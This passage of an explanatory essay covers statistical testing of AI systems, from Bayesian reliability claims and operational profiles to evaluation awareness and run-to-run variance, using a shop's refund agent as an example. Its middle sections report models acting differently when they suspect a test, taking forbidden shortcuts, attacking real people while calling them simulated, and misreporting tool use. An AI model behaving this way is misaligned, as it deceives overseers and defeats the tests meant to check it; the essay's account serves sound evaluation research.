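The numerator is the chance that the system is good and passes. The denominator adds the chance that it is bad and passes. As n grows, the bad system's term shrinks faster than the good system's, so a system that passes is more likely to be good.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at a rate 100 times lower. With 90 per cent prior confidence that it met the goal, a fleet needed 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the miles required by the failure-free formula. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it needed 476 million miles. The table adds a middle row and a column for the shop, calculated with the same formula and a goal of 1 wrong payment in a million.

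| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death | Refund tests without a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |

If the engineer's prior confidence θ is 50 per cent, the required number of tests is almost the same as under the formula that ignores prior knowledge. At 95 per cent, no tests would be required, because the engineer would have been confident enough before starting. The method protects against hidden assumptions in the shape of the prior, but not against an engineer who sets θ too high.

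The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however many miles the fleet drives, because the engineer gave no reason to believe one. By the formula Zhao and colleagues give, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior then assigns good cars the lowest allowed rate, one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. A death at that rate is almost impossible, so it becomes strong evidence that the car is a bad one. Under the one-failure version of the failure-free formula, the total would rise only from 275 million miles to about 435 million. All these figures assume that developers leave the car unchanged during the test.

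### When a clean record becomes suspicious

Conservative Bayesian inference can also account for doubts about the tests. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied it to a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system and found that assuming independent tests could make the result "extremely optimistic".

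Their other paper of that year gives the example of a system with a goal of 1 failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 1 in 21,000 on the failure rate, at 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor thinks there is even a 0.35 per cent chance that the tests are linked, so that one success makes the next more likely, the same tests support a limit of only 1 in 10. That is the worst case the assessor's beliefs allow, not a forecast.

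Salako and Zhao found that confidence in such a system first rises with each clean test, then peaks and falls. An engineer who thinks a system fails about once in 100,000 uses should expect some failures in 10 million tests. If none appear, it becomes increasingly likely that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is not reporting failures. A few recorded failures can help because they show that the oracle works and that the results can vary. The exception is a system so simple that it may have no faults, which would also explain why no test failed.

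Revisiting their earlier paper after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that engineers could now simulate far more tests than before. The limit on a claim had often moved from the number of tests to trust in the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each test passed. A team that runs 10 million simulated requests overnight and sees no failures can use the rule of three to claim a very small failure rate, but it should believe that rate only if it thinks the oracle is wrong no more often than that.

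### Can a learned system earn a strong prior?

The difference between 69 million and 476 million miles comes entirely from what engineers believed beforehand, so it matters whether they can justify a strong belief about a system that learned its behaviour from data.

Zhao and colleagues think engineers can sometimes justify a value for θ. Driverless cars usually have safety systems separate from the learned driver, such as a monitor that stops the car when something goes wrong. These systems are fairly simple and may not need machine learning, so engineers can check them with the methods they already use for aircraft and reactors. They would then estimate θ by looking at similar systems that passed the same checks in the past and calculating what share turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use.

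Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful. In their account, a strong prior comes from understanding how a system works and why it is safe. Engineers cannot understand AI components in this way, so systems that contain them "may therefore be ineligible" for conservative Bayesian inference. They accept that a simple guard can make up for this if it can detect danger on its own, as when an ordinary navigation system detects that a drone has left its permitted area. But a car's guard has to detect pedestrians, and it usually does so with the same kind of learned software that it is supposed to check. Simpler guards miss some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions.

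A developer's track record can also justify some belief in a system, but its support is limited. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. Starting from ignorance about the method, they put the chance that it succeeds again after n successes in a row at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes would give 90 per cent, the strong prior in the table. But each success would have to be a system known to meet the goal, which for cars is one death in about 9 billion miles. Nobody has even one car known to meet that goal, and learned systems change so much between generations that earlier ones might not count as similar.

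Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger argument for driverless cars as a whole, though not for every system with a learned part. The shop can guard its agent with ordinary code that allows refunds only to the card used for the order. Engineers can read that code and have good reason to trust it. But if the agent chooses the order, it may pick 1034 when the customer meant 1043, and the guard will allow the payment, just as a car's guard will allow a path through a pedestrian the cameras missed. The owner could instead have customers log in and click on the order they want to return, so that ordinary code supplies the order number without involving the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same kind of change for a driverless shuttle bus, which could run on its own track so that it doesn't need to recognize other traffic. With customers selecting their own orders, the shop's owner could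 defend a strong prior about wrong payments and might need only 7,500 tests. The agent would still decide whether a jacket looks unused. The owner would have no such guard against wrongful refusals, so those failures would have to be counted in the ordinary way.

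## Drawing tests that match real use

Suppose the shop sets its limit for wrongful refusals at 1 in 100 requests. The formulas for the number of tests hold only if the owner picks requests in the same proportions as customers send them. If the owner makes up 300 requests and the system wrongly refuses none of them, the result applies only to the kinds of request the owner thought of.

### Building an operational profile

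An operational profile lists the kinds of input a system receives in real use and how often each kind occurs. The shop can build one from its log of past requests to staff. The owner picks 2,000 requests at random from a full year, since a single month could miss the returns after Christmas. A person then sorts them into categories, and each category's share of the sample becomes its weight.

Requests should go in separate categories if the agent probably handles them with different success rates. Gifts need their own category because the person who writes to the agent is not the person who paid. Requests about red jackets and blue jackets can probably share one. The estimated weights of rare categories are imprecise. If gifts make up 1 per cent of requests, a sample of 2,000 will usually contain between 11 and 29 of them, so the estimated share will usually fall between about 0.6 and 1.4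 per cent.

Logs also have gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied ChatGPT conversations but left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached. They note that their figures best describe the remaining traffic. If the shop's log also leaves out conversations with attachments, it will contain few complaints about damaged goods, because customers usually send a photograph with those.

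### A rare category that causes most failures

The table shows an invented profile for the shop's 100,000 monthly requests, along with the agent's true rate of wrongful refusals, which the owner does not know. The last column shows how many failures the owner should expect from 200 tests of each kind.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Wrongly refused | Failures a month | Failures in 200 tests |
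|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer changed their mind | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 0.2 |
| Item arrived damaged | 20% | 0.2% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Shop sent the wrong item | 6% | 0.5% | 30 | 1 |
| Return of part of an order | 3% | 1% | 30 | 2 |
| Gift returned by its recipient | 1% | 40% | 400 | 80 |

The agent wrongly refuses 570 requests a month, or 0.57 per cent, which is within the limit. Gifts cause 70 per cent of those failures. An owner who runs 200 tests of each kind and counts the failures without weighting them will see about 84 in 1,000, or 8.4 per cent. That is nearly 15 times the true rate, so the owner will reject an agent that meets its claim. An owner who leaves out gifts will underestimate the rate at about 0.17 per cent and won't learn that the shop turns away 400 entitled customers a month.

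The owner can correct the first mistake by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real requests and adding up the results:

failure rate = Σ (share of category) × (failure rate in category)

On average this gives the right answer, 0.57 per cent, but 200 tests are too few for the most common category, changed-mind. One failure among those 200 tests adds 0.35 percentage points to the estimate, so a single chance failure can change the result substantially. One failure among the 200 gift tests adds only 0.005 percentage points.

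Statisticians reduce this problem by setting each category's number of tests in proportion to its share of requests times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(f(1 − f)) for a failure rate f. With 1,000 tests, the rule assigns about 510 to changed minds and 110 to gifts, and the owner picks requests at random within each category. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then about 0.14 percentage points. If the owner picked 1,000 requests at random from the whole log, it would be 0.24, and reducing it to 0.14 would take about 3,000 requests. To use the rule, the owner needs a rough guess at each failure rate, which a small trial can supply. The rule assigns no tests to a category that the owner believes never fails, so every category should have a minimum number of tests.

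For the stricter claim about paying the wrong person, the owner hopes to see no failures. The simplest choice is a plain random sample of the whole log, because the rule of three applies to it directly.

### Modelling the operational design domain

Some systems have no log to sample. For example, a railway that wants a driverless train to detect obstacles has few recordings of people on the track in snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes building the profile as a statistical model.

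Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats and recognizes 95 per cent of cats but only 85 per cent of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. If the developer had promised 90 per cent in Germany, the second tester would have wrongly rejected the classifier.

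For the railway, the modeller starts with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can appear in the domain, with its properties. A track has a type, a number of sections and a curvature for each section. The weather has properties such as wind speed and temperature. The modeller splits each property into classes, such as "weak wind" and "strong wind", and a combination of classes describes one kind of scene. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep splitting until the system is likely to fail equally often on all scenes of the same kind.

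The modeller then needs a probability for every kind of scene, and there are far too many to write down. Wiesbrock has the modeller state only how often each class occurs on its own and how the properties depend on each other. For example, snow falls only when it is cold, and high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves than urban ones. An algorithm combines these statements into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each choice can depend on earlier choices. To produce a test, a program picks a type of line, then its curves, then the weather and the signals. It turns each class into a number (for example, "fast" might become 87 km/h) so that a simulator can draw the scene.

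Each test is a Bernoulli trial, meaning it ends in a pass or a failure and has the same probability of failure every time. Some scenes are much harder than others, but the probability stays the same because each test draws a new scene from the same model, so the sample-size formulas are valid. Wiesbrock suggests planning for a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and limiting both the chance of rejecting that system and the chance of accepting one that only just reaches the limit. For the shop's wrong payments, Wiesbrock's formula gives a test of about 200,000 requests, which an agent with half the allowed failure rate would pass four times out of five and an agent at the limit would pass one time in twenty.

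A tester can also reuse old results by assigning each test to its kind of scene and reweighting the results to match the model, as the shop did with its categories. Reweighting changes the confidence level, and it cannot help with kinds of scene that nobody tested.

Even representative tests produce an average, which can hide a group that the system treats badly, such as customers who write in Welsh. Wiesbrock describes a detector that may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. Suppose it misses 1 light-skinned person in 10 billion and 1 dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally common. Its average miss rate is then almost exactly at the limit, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. The tester therefore has to show that each group meets the limit, using tests from that group alone. The shop could also test gift returns separately if it decides that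 refusing 40 per cent of them is unacceptable whatever the average.

The method is only as good as the modeller's knowledge. Wiesbrock admits that nobody with realistic resources can systematically split the scenes as finely as the rule requires, but reports experiments in which even rough statistical models clearly outperformed picking combinations of properties without regard to how common they are. The railway example is deliberately crude, and its cars do not slow down as they approach a level crossing. If the modeller forgets fog, no test drawn from the model will include it, whereas a log would at least contain any fog that occurred while it was running.

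### Distribution shift

A profile describes past use, so it can stop matching real use soon after the owner builds it. Suppose gifts rise from 1 to 5 per cent of the shop's requests in January. With the failure rates in the table, the agent's overall failure rate rises from 0.57 to about 2.2 per cent, more than twice the limit. The change in requests is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system received in training or testing and those it receives in use.

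In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for ImageNet, the standard collection that Lohn used, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, now known as ImageNetV2, though their ranking stayed mostly the same. Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in how the replication matched the photographs' difficulty, leaving less than four points unexplained. Whichever explanation is right, a careful attempt to draw from the same source produced a noticeably different test.

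Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI changing the models' instructions, not from changes in users. The researchers also forecast misbehaviour using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent conversations, so the older data was less accurate but still useful.

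Releasing a system changes who uses it. People who never wrote to the shop's staff may write to an agent that answers at midnight, and some will try to talk it into a refund they are not owed. Williams and colleagues warn that past conversations may not resemble those that a more capable model attracts. No log from before release contains these requests, so the owner will need data collected after release.

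### Leaked tests and long conversations

A test item also stops representing real use if the system has seen it in training. Suppose a developer trains the refund agent on examples that include the owner's 300 test requests. The agent may then answer all 300 correctly because it has learned those answers, without getting any better at handling new customers' requests.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which often includes published tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models on a popular public set of problems and on more than a thousand new ones that people wrote in the same style. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. In an experiment described in The Decoder's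 *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified particular public benchmarks from their questions. That does not prove that it knew the answers, but it is a good reason to distrust its scores on those benchmarks. The shop can avoid the problem by keeping its test requests away from whoever trains the agent and by drawing new ones from the log for each test.

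Tests can also be too short. When a request takes several messages, the failure rate per message looks lower than the rate per request. Testing single messages also misses mistakes that build up, such as a misread order number in the second message that spoils the next three.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a model built for long tasks, whose internal use it paused after several incidents. It concluded that tests should match both the length and the mix of real tasks, and it reported that improving the model on tests made from the incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Simulating whole conversations may not always be necessary, though. Williams and colleagues tested only the next reply in existing conversations, and in early trials they found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. Their method keeps the real length of the conversation, but an older model wrote the earlier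 replies.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can match real use in all these respects and still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and acts differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". An image classifier cannot recognize a test, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests. The refund agent, for example, might recognize a test from a customer named "Test User 4".

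Researchers measure models' awareness of being tested in several ways, which give very different numbers. One way is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. According to The Decoder, Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95 and people scored 0.996. The models also guessed "test" too often. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses a similar method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Short questions are more common among its test transcripts and coding sessions among its real ones, so a different mix could change the score.

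Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests to put the answer in a file with a typical test name. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying the model out or wanted help with homework.

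Another way is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of such tests, against 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Newer models raise the possibility far more often. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This measure counts a model that briefly wonders whether it is in a test the same as one that is sure, so it sets a low bar.

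A model's written reasoning can also understate its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, cites the British institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are public. In each of them, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same kind of scale that Needham and colleagues used. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

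### Recognition and changed behaviour

A model can recognize every test and still give good test results, as long as it behaves the same way in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), calls this evaluation invariance. The results become misleading when the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1 per cent of requests when it suspects a test and on 1 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of the owner's tests, the owner will measure a failure rate of 0.28 per cent. If it suspects one in 5 per cent of real requests, the shop's actual failure rate will be about 0.96 per cent. Running more of the same tests would make the owner more confident in the 0.28 per cent figure without bringing it closer to the actual rate.

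Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to count the cases where awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. According to cheema, a judge model scored each transcript using readings of the model's internal activity, and a score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is narrower than the British institute's 96 per cent, but cheema objects that it still doesn't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A tester needs both to correct a measured failure rate.

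People usually fear that models behave better in tests than in use, and some evidence supports them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a coding task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

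OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models did in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with how they did in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

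The models' beliefs about what the test was for seem to explain the result. Runs in which a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Runs in which it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow, succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. A model that took the warning for a planted instruction probably thought that ignoring it was right. When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, the success rate did not change significantly, but naming the right objective raised it a lot and naming the wrong one lowered it a lot. That may also explain the effect on Fable 5.2, since the line peralice added mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. The comparison between tests and real work was only approximate, and six models is a small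 sample. Even so, a buyer cannot assume that a model scores better when it recognizes a test, or correct for recognition by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

Models also make the reverse mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

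### Tests built from real usage

Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with instructions describing a real deployment still gave a 15 to 55 per cent probability that they were in a test. Developers have instead tried to make the tests more realistic, and the most direct way is to build them from real usage.

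Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by running the same grading model on real conversations. In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than the rates in traditional tests.

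Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, 54 per cent. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay as it was with the previous model worked about as well as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed.

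The simulation's largest error was on what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but real use produced 35.2. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. If the surroundings had matched exactly, using older conversations would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at worst. The shop could easily make the same kind of mistake by replaying a request from March with the agent's clock set to June. Nearly every return would then look too late, and the agent would refuse refunds it would have paid in March.

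Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the test has to supply whatever the tools would have returned. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses for OpenAI's internal coding agents. At first, a judge model shown a real continuation and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 per cent of the time. Giving the simulating model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and some other help raised the figure to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that surroundings which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a task is a test even when it was taken from real use.

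Other developers use real traffic to check how realistic their tests are. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam language model mentioned tests about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. In those tests, it sometimes pointed out the attempt, which its developers thought might be a good habit. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company doesn't consider this enough and intends to keep using other arguments for its models' safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

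A simulation is also limited by its size, like any other sample. Williams and colleagues note that a million conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public set of conversations, as a substitute, and it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The shop is better placed than most evaluators of large models because it owns its log and can replay last month's requests to any agent a vendor offers.

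## Why passing one input says little about similar inputs

The refund agent might approve a return from a customer who writes, "I'd like to send back a jumper. It was a gift from my aunt," but refuse one from a customer with the same rights who writes, "my aunt got me this jumper, wrong size, can i send it back". Engineers call a system brittle if it does well on some inputs but fails on others that look nearly the same.

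A random sample of real requests still gives a fair estimate of a brittle agent's failure rate, but only until customers start writing differently.

### Inputs close to a boundary

An image classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score. The shop's classifier of returned goods would give some possible photographs equal scores for "damaged" and "undamaged", and these photographs form a boundary between the two labels. A very small alteration can change the label of a photograph near the boundary.

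Simple arithmetic explains why ordinary photographs can lie so close to it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the label according to whether the total is above or below zero. If someone changes every number by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by:

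ε × Σ |weight|

If the weights are all about the same size, changing all 150,528 numbers so that each change pushes the total the same way has 150,528 times the effect of changing one number. If the changes went up and down at random, most would cancel out, and the typical effect would be only √150,528, or about 388, times that of changing one number. A deliberate pattern therefore moves the total about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength, so a pattern too faint to see can change a photograph's label when ordinary graininess would not.

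In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. The altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues argued that these examples exist because neural networks behave much like weighted sums, so many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with over 99 per cent confidence, after such a change.

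By 2020, according to Lohn, researchers were publishing thousands of papers a year on adversarial examples. Many tried to defend classifiers by adding altered pictures to the training data. Others compressed pictures before classifying them or smoothed the network's response so that only a larger change would alter the label. These defences often failed when attackers changed their methods.

Lohn treats deliberate attack as partly separate from certifying a system for ordinary use. Cars aren't considered brittle just because someone who knows them can drain the brake fluid, and snow does not adapt to fool a camera. This reasoning is fair for weather but less reassuring for a shop whose AI system handles refunds, since some customers will try different wordings until one works.

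Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer for a given picture. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these methods are orders of magnitude behind current vision models. Researchers still compare them on small pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide. The report says that scaling them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that power chatbots and agents, is infeasible. The proofs also usually cover small changes to pixels, and a simple limit on pixel changes cannot describe how a change in the weather alters a picture.

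### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose warehouse staff photographed all the damaged goods in the classifier's training data on a grey table, while customers photographed the undamaged ones at home. The classifier can score well by recognizing the table, even on test photographs, if they come from the same two sources. But if it relies on the table, it will label an undamaged mug as damaged when a customer photographs it on a grey table.

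Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the National Academies describe it as a pervasive risk of learning from statistics. Developers who suspect that the system relies on the table can also photograph undamaged goods on it, but they cannot do this for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer, which could reveal that the system relies on the table, but using them takes a lot of work.

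Models with similarly good test scores can still behave differently on other inputs. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification. They trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only details such as the random numbers used to start training. The models scored almost identically on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs.

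The same could happen to the refund agent. One version might learn to recognize gifts by the word "gift", while another learns to compare the customer's name with the buyer's. If nearly all the gift requests in the shop's log contain the word, the two versions will score nearly the same on requests from the log. But they will treat the customer with the aunt differently, and the owner will not know which version the vendor supplied. If the vendor retrains the agent on the same data, the owner may get the other version.

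*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) cites D'Amour's work and argues that a score on held-out data helps to judge a training method but guarantees nothing about the model in use. It adds that an average score counts every error equally. A missed stop sign lowers the score by the same amount whether or not someone is crossing the road.

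### A cliff or a slope

Lohn doubted the common view that a learned system works well on inputs like its training data and fails abruptly on others. The best classifiers of 2020 were too unreliable for critical systems even on familiar inputs, and Lohn expected their performance to decline gradually on unfamiliar ones.

Lohn took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, including three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening and covering parts of the picture. Each degradation had ten levels, from barely noticeable to severe. Five well-known neural networks then labelled the degraded photographs without retraining. Accuracy usually declined over several levels, but sometimes it dropped more suddenly. Under one kind of blur, it fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches did more harm than one large patch hiding the same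 area, which is a problem for cameras in snow. The networks also had different weaknesses. Two coped fairly well with changes in brightness, and another two with noise.

Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text system. The table gives the percentage of words that the system and people each got wrong.

| Kind of speech | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
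| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

People coped better with accents and noise, but the system's performance did not collapse.

The evidence for gradual decline is weaker than it looks, because a smooth average can hide sudden failures on individual inputs. Suppose a classifier labels each of 1,000 photographs correctly up to some level of blur and wrongly beyond it, and 100 photographs reach their limit at each of ten levels. Average accuracy then falls by ten percentage points per level, although the label for each photograph changes abruptly. Lohn's curves describe performance across a collection of photographs, so they don't show how close any one photograph is to being mislabeled.

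The comparison with people is also limited. Lohn did not test people on the degraded photographs, but cites an earlier study in which people did better than machines on most kinds of degradation. Lohn also notes that the training data for Deep Speech 2 may have included similar accents and noise, so some of the "unfamiliar" speech may have been familiar.

Lohn considered ordinary unreliability a larger problem than brittleness, but that depends on how often the system fails on ordinary requests. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are unusual and the agent fails on 40 per cent of them. If it also fails on 10 per cent of ordinary requests, those cause about 96 per cent of all its failures, and Lohn is right. If it fails on only 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests, the unusual ones cause about 80 per cent of the failures. Lohn's argument held for the classifiers of 2020 and still holds for any system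 that has to meet aviation's limits. An agent with a failure limit of 1 in 100 can meet that limit on ordinary requests and still exceed it overall because of the unusual ones.

### The same request, run twice

Testers need to know whether an agent responds consistently to the same request before they can tell whether it treats similar requests alike. A language model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next word. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons, including rounding in the calculations and the number of other requests the server is handling.

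*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks, using 60,000 runs from three models, each in two agent set-ups. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points might be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of such runs which found that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

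An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between attempts than its total score. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software, including an expense reimbursement much like a refund. One model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first attempt at the reimbursement and 0.10 on its third, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each attempt. Another model scored 0.10 all three times.

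Averages hide this instability because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success.

Testers therefore use two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. As *WRIT* (2026) sets out, if a task succeeds in c of n runs, its pass^k score is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

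pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If the refund agent handles a request correctly in 9 runs out of 10, then 126 of the 210 ways to choose four runs leave out the failure. The request's pass^4 score is therefore 0.6, compared with a success rate of 0.9 for single runs. The final score is the average of the pass^4 scores over all tasks.

Models can rank very differently on a single attempt than on repeated attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 17.6 per cent every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on a single attempt, with 58.3 per cent, but second on all 20, with 46.9 per cent. If each attempt had a 58.3 per cent chance of success whatever the task, GPT-6 Astra would succeed on all 20 attempts at only about one task in 50,000. It must therefore succeed consistently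 on some tasks and fail consistently on many others.

Which model is better depends on whether someone can check its work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on at least one of five runs for 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A programmer who can ask for several attempts and check them would prefer Opus 5.5. The refund agent acts on its first attempt, so the shop's owner should look at how many tasks each model got right on all five runs.

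### The same request in other words

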